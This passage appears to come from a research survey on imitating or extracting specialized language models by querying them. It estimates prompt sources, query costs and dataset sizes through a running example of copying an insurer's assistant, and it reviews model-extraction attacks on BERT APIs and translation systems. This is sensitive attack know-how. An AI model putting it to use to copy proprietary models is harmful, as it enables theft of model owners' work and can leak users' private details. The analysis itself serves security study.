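Common measures of diversity show little of this. In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), WildChat, which comes from real conversations, scores 86.6 for variety of vocabulary, Alpaca 64.1 and Evol-Instruct 60.2. But ShareGPT, which also comes from real users, scores only 59.9. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) reports an average distance in meaning between prompts of 0.93 for WildChat and 0.92 for Magpie, but such an average barely changes when one rare type of claim is missing.

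Many recent builds get their variety from sources other than the model that writes the prompts. *FineInstructions* (2026) took 4.3 million templates from real queries and filled them with material from documents, producing about 1.08 billion instructions. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of them.

*DS²-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) generates prompts for specialized domains from only a description of the task. A model lists 50 keywords, expands the list over 100 rounds with both basic and advanced concepts, and adds terms from retrieved documents. It then writes questions about these keywords at six levels, from recall to creative work. On mathematics, the researchers found that Self-Instruct with human-written domain seeds produced prompts concentrated on a few kinds of request. With 6,000 pairs per task, student models trained on the keyword-based prompts did better overall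 than those trained with existing methods.

DS²-Instruct has the generator answer each question several times and drops the question if the answers disagree too much. This filter makes sense when the generator also supplies the training answers. An imitator gets its answers from the target, and the filter would probably remove useful questions, because a tuned model differs from its base more often where the base is uncertain, as the *Nudging* measurements showed.

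### What real customers send

Language models are still poor at behaving like users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 models play the user in conversations based on WildChat. They scored the difference in behavior, with zero meaning identical. Two groups of real users differed by 0.03 on coding tasks and 0.02 on writing, while the best general-purpose model differed from real users by 0.25 on coding and 0.47 on writing. Larger models weren't reliably better.

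The researchers told the simulators what each real user wanted, which an imitator may not know. The simulators came relatively close to real users in what they requested and what background they gave, but less close in style and in how they moved a conversation along.

In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) compared generated queries with real ones from a specialized service, the search box of a British car marketplace. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 118,098 queries from structured descriptions of what a buyer wanted. These averaged 17.6 words, while the 15,304 real queries averaged 4.8. Almost half of the real queries had at most two words, such as "electric corsa" or "LHD" (left-hand drive), but only 0.9% of the generated ones were that short. Instructions to write in the clipped style of web searches brought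 the generated queries closer to real ones, but a large gap remained.

Those instructions also caused errors. The researchers took 927 generated queries that every model they had trained misread, and a panel of three language models judged that 37% of them didn't match the intended search, mostly because a condition such as a maximum price was missing. Such mismatches matter when the prompt has to fit an answer fixed in advance, but much less in imitation, where the target model answers the prompt as written.

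It is unclear how much unrealistic prompts hurt an imitator. In the car study, how closely the prompts resembled real traffic was only weakly related to how well the trained models performed. But Ventirozos and colleagues scored the models on queries written by hired annotators, so the study doesn't show how the models would do with actual customers.

For the insurer's assistant, how realistic the generated prompts need to be depends on what triggers the specialized behavior. A tidy generated question about a late report can bring out the 30-day rule just as well as an agent's hurried note. Realism matters more if the assistant treats terse notes or pasted invoices differently, or if the rule concerns something absent from the generator's training data, such as an internal form number or a discontinued policy. To cover such items, the imitator needs more than new wording. It needs seed prompts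 or documents that mention them, which outsiders may not have.

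## Prompts taken from people and public datasets

People have written millions of prompts for their own purposes, and many are public. They contain things a generator rarely produces, such as half-explained problems and odd combinations of facts. But the imitator can't choose their topics, and most of the prompts are unrelated to any given specialty.

### Three early builds

ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) was a version of LLaMA 13B trained on about 70,000 of these conversations. LMSYS removed inappropriate and low-quality conversations, split long ones into pieces and trained the model only on ChatGPT's replies.

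The shared conversations already included ChatGPT's answers, so the team paid for no queries. Training cost about $300. Someone imitating a specialized model can't expect the same saving. People are unlikely to post their conversations with an insurer's internal assistant, and ChatGPT's answer to a question about a claim doesn't contain the insurer's rules. The imitator can reuse questions from the shared conversations but has to get new answers from the target model.

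To evaluate Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. In a separate comparison, plain LLaMA scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74%, so most of the points were within reach of the base model. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 judged code and mathematics poorly. Vicuna was also weak at mathematics and reasoning. Like the Alpaca comparison, the test didn't measure fidelity.

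Koala, from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, also started from LLaMA 13B. According to the European Open Source AI Index, its data came from the web, with a focus on conversations with models such as ChatGPT, and its builders did not release all of it. They trained one version on ChatGPT's output alone and another on a mixture that added public datasets, and reported that human raters slightly preferred the first. Answers from other sources have a further drawback for imitation, because they train the student to behave like something other than the target.

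In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) took only the questions from public sources. During a week in March 2023, they sent about a million prompts to GPT-3.5-Turbo for about $500. The prompts came from an open instruction dataset, the programming forum Stack Overflow, and P3, a collection of language tasks rewritten as prompts. They then removed refusals, malformed answers and very short answers, and dropped P3 entirely because many of its prompts produced one-word answers. That left 437,605 prompt-answer pairs, so more than half of the queries went unused in training. Like Evol-Instruct's filter for short apologies, a length filter could discard an insurer's actual decisions, such as "Not covered".

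The first GPT4All model, a LoRA version of LLaMA 7B, assigned higher probability to reference answers than a similar copy of Alpaca did. However, in a later comparison by Anand and colleagues on seven standard benchmarks, GPT4All averaged 60.3 and its base model 61.0. Koala scored 62.0 and Vicuna 63.1, while their shared base scored 63.0. The students' average scores were thus close to those of their base models, though they may well have picked up ChatGPT's manner of answering, which these benchmarks don't measure.

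### LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

Two large collections have since made it much easier to find real prompts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to 25 models. The visitors came from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. They didn't register, and they consented to publication by accepting the site's terms of use.

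Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna 13B, so the answers are of limited value today. The researchers suggested keeping the prompts and having other models answer them. When they grouped prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics, coding and software made up the majority. Two groups contained many copies of the same template, which scripts may have submitted. Most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out language models.

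Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for users' conversations. Users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm separately that the researchers could publish or share their data. The released dataset has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. In a sample of 1,000, about 62% of the opening English prompts asked for creative writing or similar assistance, 14% for analysis or an explanation of a decision, and under 7% for code.

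*WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, shows odd concentrations of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A newer WildChat release runs to July 2025, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) still had 2.5 million conversations after cleaning it. The paper also reports huge spikes of non-conversational activity late in the period and analyzes only the data from before September 2024. The size of a collection can therefore overstate how many different people's questions it holds.

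The logs also contain personal matters. Zheng's team tried to remove conversations with identifying information. Zhao's team used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and replaced IP addresses with codes. But someone could still use those codes, together with browser details, to link one user's conversations.

Software that finds names can also miss other private details in a prompt. In *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), a study of queries to a legal-aid tool run by the nonprofit Frank Bold, the researcher who removed the personal information called the amount of detail people had disclosed "staggering". An imitator who replays such prompts sends these details to another company. The student model may also learn some of them, because answers often repeat facts from the question. A spouse or employer mentioned in the conversation has not agreed to its publication,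 even if the user has.

### How many prompts a specialty would find

Published topic counts give a rough estimate of how many conversations a public dataset contains on a given topic. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) grouped 295,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M into 150 topics, an average of nearly 2,000 per topic. However, the topics are broad, such as "Python" or "health queries".

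*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide. The researchers searched both collections, about two million conversations, for people seeking health information. A first filter with a language model left about 37,000 conversations. Stricter filtering and removing duplicates reduced these to 11,000, which they divided among 21 medical specialties. The average specialty has about 520 conversations, or one in 3,900 of those searched.

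The search covered only English. WildChat has 478,498 English conversations, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), and about 78% of the exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M are in English. This puts the rate at roughly one in 2,400 English conversations.

The average is too high for most narrow specialties, because general health, mental health and nutrition make up a large share of the total. But the researchers excluded students and health professionals, whose questions an imitator could use.

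People probably ask chatbots about property insurance less often than about health, so a few hundred relevant questions is a reasonable guess for the insurer's field. If one in ten of 520 questions drew answers that reflected the company's own rules, the imitator would get about 50 useful pairs, compared with the 1,000 assumed in the earlier coverage formula example.

Filtering prompts before querying the target greatly reduces the cost of querying. At the invented prices used earlier for short answers, sending all two million prompts would cost about $5,500, while sending 520 would cost about $1.40, though the imitator still has to pay for the filtering. A few hundred real questions may be most valuable as seeds for a generator, since they show how people in the field phrase their questions and what they leave out.

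### Real questions with new answers

In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether human prompts are better than generated ones. They took the first message from each non-toxic conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed duplicates, and had newer open models answer the remaining 453,889 prompts.

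The comparison was with Magpie, whose prompts come from a model. In two tests, the same model answered both kinds of prompt, the number of pairs was equal, and the student was Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 scored the students' answers from 1 to 10:

| Model that answered | Training pairs | Human prompts | Magpie prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

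Human prompts clearly did better in these tests, but their advantage may be somewhat inflated. To make the sets the same size, the researchers kept the highest-rated pairs from a much larger human set, so selection may explain part of the gain. Zheng and colleagues had also warned that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MT-Bench, the set of 80 conversations used for scoring. Still, the result agrees with the smaller advantage that Luo and colleagues found for human-written reasoning questions.

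The model that answered the prompts mattered much more than the source of the prompts. A student trained on the best original answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M scored 4.15, compared with 6.82 for one trained on the full set of new answers from Llama 3.1 405B.

One student, OLMo 2 13B, was an exception. It scored 6.49 with human prompts and 6.85 with a Magpie set that included follow-up questions. With the human prompts, its first answers were better but its second answers were much worse, probably because Ma and colleagues had kept only opening messages. An imitator who uses only single questions should expect a similar problem when trying to copy how a target handles a whole conversation.

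### Exams, forums and manuals

An imitator can also take prompts from the target's own field. Public exam questions are easy to collect, and they come with correct answers that can be used to measure the student's capability. Liu and colleagues combine LMSYS-Chat-1M with 11 public question sets on subjects such as science, mathematics and common sense. They use only the questions and let the target supply the answers. Researchers have also queried a medical model with public exam questions, as described later.

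The drawback of using exams for a company's model is that they test what a profession agrees on, which the public base model has probably learned too, so p could be low even if every question is about insurance.

Forum posts are closer to real problems. A homeowner who describes a leak and a disputed claim supplies facts on which companies may differ. But forum data usually captures a single question. Paruchuri and colleagues note that existing public datasets of real health questions, drawn from patient forums and web searches, contain no follow-up messages. In the chatbot conversations they collected, 45% included at least one.

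Manuals and product documentation contain few questions, so the imitator has to generate them from the text. In backtranslation, a model reads a passage and writes an instruction that the passage would answer. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes an earlier dataset of 41,800 pairs made this way from web pages. An imitator could do the same with an insurer's published policy booklet, then discard the passage and send the instruction to the assistant.

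This could solve a problem with generated prompts, because the booklet names the company's actual products and forms. It would also direct queries to clauses on which insurers differ. But a booklet contains only what the company tells its customers. If the 30-day limit is an internal practice, no passage will prompt a direct question about it, though a question about late reports might still reveal it. There is little direct evidence on how well this works against a specialized target.

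### Where public questions differ from real traffic

Exam questions normally include every fact needed to answer them, but real users leave facts out, often because they don't know which ones matter. *LexPilot* (2026) reports a small experiment in which eight law students and eight students without legal training read about a real case for two minutes, then wrote a request for advice from memory. Their requests were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%.

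People also ask about their own circumstances more than about general principles. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) studied 2,122 WildChat conversations and found that 71.1% of those with legal content sought personal or practical guidance. They deliberately included many legal conversations, so the study doesn't show how common such requests are in WildChat as a whole.

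Many questions also contain an assumption. Paruchuri's team found that about 23% of messages asking about treatment were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these, and both judged the suggested treatment inappropriate in 18.

These differences affect what the student can learn. Suppose an agent tells the insurer's assistant about a leak but not when the customer found it, and the assistant asks for the date. A student trained only on complete, exam-style questions has no examples of this behavior, so it may guess or give a general answer instead. Similarly, if no training prompt contains a false assumption, the student has no examples of the assistant correcting one. A test that also uses only exam-style questions would miss both failures.

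Public questions from laypeople don't perfectly match this target either, because the assistant's users are insurance agents. They know the company's terms and may write "gradual leak, reported day 34, cover?" where a homeowner would write a paragraph. Outsiders rarely have such messages, but a rival insurer with its own agents has many and could send them to the target, as providers say some AI companies have done with their own users' conversations.

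## Controlled experiments on the breadth, quality and number of prompts

The published builds differ in base model, target, prompts and training all at once, so comparing them rarely shows which choice mattered. A controlled experiment varies the prompts and keeps the rest the same. Most of these experiments measure capability, not fidelity, and most use a general model as the target.

### Broad and narrow imitation

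In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether open models could catch up with ChatGPT by imitating it. They compared two sets of training data. The broad set contained about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, plus ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset and from Discord chatbots. The narrow set contained only short factual questions like those in Natural Questions, a benchmark about Wikipedia topics. To make the narrow set, they took ten question-answer pairs from the benchmark, showed ChatGPT five at a time and had it write 6,000 more.

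The students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 or 13 billion. The broad data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

Students trained by broad imitation scored no higher than their base models on tests of knowledge, coding and factual questions, and sometimes lower. Using a larger base model helped, but training on more conversations didn't. Even so, when about 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, they rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

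The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untrained LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt again, it used a list 83% of the time. The raters apparently took confident, well-organized answers for correct ones.

The narrow set had a very different effect. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

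| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 narrow examples | 22 | 27 |

With the 13B model, the narrow examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the base model and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from the form of the answers, because the benchmark requires an exact match with a reference answer. This favors a student that has learned to reply in a few words over one that has learned to write paragraphs.

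This contrast suggests that a specialized model is easier to imitate than a general one, because the imitator can spend every query on one field. If the student also starts from the target's own base, it doesn't have to make up for weaker pretraining, which was the main obstacle in the ChatGPT experiments. Gudibande and colleagues similarly warned that companies that rely on off-the-shelf models and private fine-tuning data may be comparatively vulnerable. However, LLaMA's pretraining data probably included many of the Wikipedia facts in the narrow test, but it did not include any insurer's internal rules.

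The finding dates from May 2023, when open base models were much weaker than today's, but more recent work also shows large gains from narrow imitation. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.76% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K before training and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The low starting score suggests that part of the base model's problem was failing to give answers in the expected form. On MATH, which has harder problems, the student's score rose from 1% to only 12% to 16%.

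A narrow skill may also take few examples. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) found that student models needed only a small number of documents to learn to include a legal opinion's main arguments in a summary, and that further documents helped little. A larger adapter didn't change this, so the adapter's size wasn't what limited the improvement.

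Training on answers to narrow prompts can transfer more than the skill the prompts cover. The targets in *Imprinting* (2026) included models tuned to accept harm more or less readily to achieve a practical goal. Students trained on answers to knowledge questions became better at such questions and also picked up how readily the target accepted harm, though less reliably when the target came from the Mistral family. This resembles the transfer of style found in 2023. An imitator who asks only about claims may still copy much of the assistant's general manner.

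### A thousand chosen examples

Also in May 2023, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for using few prompts. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples: 750 from community forums and how-to articles, 200 that they wrote themselves and 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Human judges tended to prefer the resulting model's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

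A 7B model was then trained on different datasets, and ChatGPT graded its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, training on varied questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, led to higher scores than training on uniform how-to questions. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it further.

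LIMA is only indirect evidence about imitation, because people wrote most of its training answers. It also measured general approval, which stopped rising early in the ChatGPT experiments too, even though the student models still lacked knowledge. A plateau in approval may mean that a student has learned what a good answer looks like, not that it has nothing more to learn.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, applied the idea to reasoning and scored the results by correct answers. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then reduced the set in three steps:

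1. **Quality.** They removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581. They kept 384 from sources they trusted without further filtering.
2. **Difficulty.** They removed every question that either of two open Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** They repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question from it, favoring those with long reasoning, until they had 1,000.

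The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, originally scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The table gives its scores after training on different selections. MATH500 contains competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
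| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 by all three criteria | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Full pool of about 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few answers looks dramatic. The student trained on the 1,000 selected examples solved 15, the one trained on random examples solved 11, and the one trained on the full pool solved 16. The 95% confidence interval for the full pool's advantage over the selected 1,000 runs from −13 to +20 percentage points. On the other two tests, selection beat random choice by 2.4 and 5.6 points. Selection probably helped, but the experiment is too small to show that 1,000 selected examples are as good as all 59,000.

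The number of queries, 59,029, matters more to an imitator than the size of the training set. The team queried the target about every question before selecting any, and the length of the target's reasoning was one of the selection criteria. Selection reduced training from 394 GPU hours to 7 but did not reduce the number of queries. This work therefore does not show that 1,000 queries are enough, because 1,000 is the size of the training set.

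The difficulty filter requires known correct answers but not the target's answers. The two Qwen models attempted each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked their attempts against the correct answers, and the filter removed questions the student could already handle. An imitator with an answer key could apply the filter before querying the target, and would similarly like to avoid questions on which the target and its base agree. But nobody outside the insurer has an answer key for its rules, so this exact filter isn't available for a specialized target.

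### Question sources and repeated answers

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. Each run trained the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 pairs, usually with the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the target. They changed one step of the process at a time and averaged the student's scores over eight tests in mathematics, code and science.

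The source of the questions mattered a great deal. Among 27 sources of coding questions, the best gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. Small sources had to repeat questions to reach 31,600, so part of this gap may reflect a shortage of distinct questions. Whether people or models had written the questions made no consistent difference. On the mathematics tests, the best model-written source gave a score of 58.8 and the best human-written source 58.5. The advantage that Ma and colleagues found for human prompts in general conversation may therefore not extend to well-defined problems.

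Combining many sources made the results worse. The two best coding sources together scored 41.3, and the top 16 scored 36.4. The researchers concluded that quality mattered more than diversity. But they added sources in order of rank, so each larger mixture also contained worse material, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The result also doesn't contradict LIMA's, because a single source can contain very different questions.

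For a specialized target, these results favor prompts from a good source in the right field over a wide mixture. But a single source may leave out rare kinds of claim, and average scores like these would barely show the loss.

Guha and colleagues also found useful ways to choose questions before querying the target, whereas the length criterion in *s1* requires the target's answers. For code, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of each question and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had a small model answer the questions and kept those with the longest answers. Compared with random choice, the best filters improved average scores by about 4% in mathematics and 6% in code.

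The researchers then asked the target the same question several times. With 16 answers per question, 31,600 pairs need only about 1,975 distinct questions. In science, after removing exact duplicates, the average was 35.0 with one answer per question, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with 16. The differences are small, but the student did no worse without most of the distinct questions.

This probably works because a reasoning model can solve one problem in many ways, and each solution is a new demonstration. Sixteen answers about the same leaking pipe, however, would repeat the same 30-day rule. The student might learn from them how the assistant varies its wording, but it would not learn anything about roofs.

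Discarding doubtful answers made little difference. Students learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on several of the tests. A target model's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how easily a student can learn from it, and someone imitating a particular company's model can't choose a different target.

### Does the student only learn to use what it knows?

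The main objection to the results with small sets is that fine-tuning may only bring out what the base model already knows. Zhou and colleagues proposed this themselves as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which form of answer to use. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly suggest that their training "just activates" an existing ability to reason. *LIMO* (2025), which reported 57.1% on AIME after training on 817 examples, explicitly makes it a condition that the base model already contains the necessary knowledge.

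If that is right, small sets say little about a specialist whose value lies in facts its base has never seen.

Several results support the objection. Broad imitation in 2023 gave students a new style but no new knowledge. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found that models gained most from fine-tuning on reasoning if their pretraining had already included reasoning data. The strongest evidence comes from training on wrong answers. The grader in *s1* judged only 53.6% of the chosen answers correct, yet the student improved greatly. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained one student only on solutions with correct final answers and another only on solutions with wrong ones. The second did about as well, and slightly better on some tests. Students in these experiments were evidently learning how to work through a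 problem, whereas a student could not learn a fact such as a 30-day limit from examples that give the wrong number of days.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. Scores in mathematics, coding and other tasks kept rising with more examples, following a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied performance by about the same factor. They also found that suitable training made models much better at using new knowledge. According to a summary of their work in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve.

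Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the dispute into a question about quantities. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program may contain training examples, an adapter or a prompt, all in compressed form. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three base models tested scored above 29.6% unaided. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. So a tiny amount of information can produce most of the performance, though the last few points may need far more. These lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program might reach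 the same score.

New knowledge can also be small when measured the same way. Picking one number of days out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, which is why nine yes-or-no questions were enough to find the insurer's limit. A thousand such limits would take about 8,500 bits, plus the words that explain when each applies. The objection is right that a student can't get these rules from its base, but learning them doesn't necessarily take an enormous dataset. The imitator's difficulty is finding the prompts that reveal them.

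### Results with newer base models

Kopiczko and colleagues tested Olmo3-7B and two Qwen3 base models with the total amount of training held constant. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on three reasoning tests after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but 17% after one pass over 51,200. Much of the difference came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which the model did 89% of the time after 32 passes and 24% of the time after one.

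This result is mainly about training and isn't strong support for small sets, because an imitator who has collected 51,200 answers can train on them for as many passes as the computing budget allows. It is more useful to compare sets at the same number of passes, where more prompts helped mainly when the target was stronger. With 16 passes and Qwen3-8B as the target, accuracy rose from 26.1% with 400 examples to 35.5% with 1,600. With the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the target, it barely changed, from 20.6% to 20.8%.

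Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, directly challenged the idea that less is more. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from a pool of 2.8 million, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 500,000 of the resulting examples. Both students kept improving as the number of examples grew, even when the examples were chosen at random. Choosing difficult questions whose solutions used varied strategies made each example somewhat more useful. Guha and colleagues also saw steady gains from 316 to 31,600 examples and eventually trained on 1.2 million.

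The size of the student may explain part of the disagreement. *s1* and *LIMO* used a student with 32 billion parameters, while the experiments in which more data worked better used students with seven or eight billion. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also notes that the smallest training sets work best with larger models. But more data doesn't always help a small student much. In *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B scored 10.2 on MATH before imitation and only 11.4 after training on the full dataset.

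Selection methods have continued to improve. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) matched OpenThinker-7B, an earlier student from the OpenThoughts project, with 5,000 selected mathematics examples instead of 89,000. But a method that works for one student may fail for another. In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026), an existing selection method ranked second among those tested on Llama 3.1 but was barely better than random selection on Qwen2.5. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the quality and structure of examples matter more than their number, and that adding data can hurt performance.

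These experiments clearly supersede one part of the 2023 finding. Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation did not improve problem solving, but the *s1* student rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME with 1,000 examples. Its Gemini target scored 60.0%. Better base models and visible reasoning probably both contributed. In *The Distillation Game*, a student that learned from questions and answers without the reasoning reached only 3.4% on GSM8K. A service that returns only a decision on a claim gives an imitator much less to learn from than one that also shows its reasoning.

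The starting model still matters. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's answers to coding problems. The student remained about 11% behind the released version of Qwen3-8B, which its developer had extensively post-trained. If an insurer customized a released chat model, an imitator would probably do better to start from that model than from its base version.

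These results don't show how many queries it takes to learn a company's private rules, because the tests mostly measure general skills that the base model already partly has. Even if a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to teach those rules, the imitator would need more queries than that to find those examples. If one prompt in ten brings out a rule, the earlier coverage formula gives about 10,000 queries.

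## Experiments on specialized targets: translation, code, reading comprehension and medicine

Researchers have also tried to copy models that do one kind of work, such as translating text or answering medical questions. A student can score well in these experiments without learning anything from the target, because its base model may already have the skill or public data may teach it just as well. The best check is to compare the student with one that never saw the target's answers. Some well-known results look much weaker after that comparison.

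### Classifiers and random words

BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, processes text but doesn't generate it. Developers add an output layer and fine-tune the model to label text. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) built four such target models from public datasets and copied each with a student model that also started from BERT.

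They tried two sources of queries. One was random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, strung together without grammar. The other was real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs. For tasks with a passage and a question, they made the question by drawing words at random from the passage, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark. They sent as many queries as the target had training examples, then scored the students on each task's real test questions:

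| Task | Queries | Target | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text | Agreement with target, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive or negative? | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Find the answer in a passage (F1) | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | 76.1% | failed to learn | 66.8% | 72.5% |

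F1 measures the word overlap between two answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated from the prices of similar Google services that each of these sets of queries would cost between $5 and $388.

A student trained only on nonsense could thus classify real reviews almost as well as the target. This is partly because a classifier labels every input, so every query reveals something about the specialized behavior, and p in the coverage formula is close to 1.

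Much of the imitation's success also came from pretraining. On the passage task, a student without BERT's pretraining scored 79.5 after training on the target's answers to the original questions, but only 58.9 after training on the target's answers to Wikipedia text. The BERT student scored only 4.5 points below a model trained on the original data.

A stronger base model helped the student more than one that matched the target's. When the target used the smaller version of BERT, a student built on the larger version did better than one built on the smaller. A student built on XLNet, a more capable model of the time, scored 89.2 on the passage task, compared with 86.1 for the BERT student. Wang and colleagues' results with image classifiers suggested the opposite, because a student with a different base from the target's lost more than 30 points.

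The result for yes-or-no questions is weaker than it looks, because always choosing the more common answer scores 62.1%. A fairer measure is the share of the target's advantage that the student recovers:

R = (s − b) / (t − b)

Here s is the student's score, t is the target's, and b is the score available without queries. For the yes-or-no questions, R is 4.7/14, or about 34%. With 471,350 queries, 50 times as many, the student scored 72.7% and R rose to about 76%.

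The students on the three classification tasks learned from the target's probabilities. Training them on only the target's chosen labels lowered their accuracy by less than one point. Hiding probabilities therefore protected these targets much less than it protected the simple models of Tramèr and colleagues.

Nonsense queries have a drawback even for classifiers. Krishna and colleagues trained five copies of the passage target that differed only in their random starting point. The copies' answers agreed at 90.4 F1 on real test questions but at only 41.2 F1 on random-word questions, so many of a target's answers to nonsense evidently depend on its starting point. Students learned more from the questions on which all five copies agreed.

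The drawback is much larger when the target can decline to answer. SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of the passage task, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. The target declined 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia ones. Students trained on these responses scored 48.8 and 64.3, respectively, while the target scored 80.4. *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (2020) reports a similarly low score of 57.9 for a copy trained with Wikipedia text.

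An assistant that writes text is closer to this last target than to the review classifier. If an imitator sent random words to the insurer's assistant, the assistant would probably ask for clarification. The imitator would learn how it does that but nothing about claims.

### Translation services

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) first targeted a German-to-English translation model they had trained themselves on transcripts of TED talks. They measured success by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

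Imitation still worked with queries from outside the domain, but it needed more of them. The target scored 34.6, and a student trained on its translations of the same talks scored 34.4. Another student trained on translations of three times as many sentences from European Parliament debates, a very different kind of text, and scored 33.9.

To measure fidelity, the researchers also calculated BLEU between the student's translations and the target's. It was 69.7 for the student that used the talks and 67.7 for the one that used the debates, but only 62.1 between two models trained on identical data from different random starting points. Many later studies lack this valuable baseline, which shows how similar two models become simply by learning the same task from the same data.

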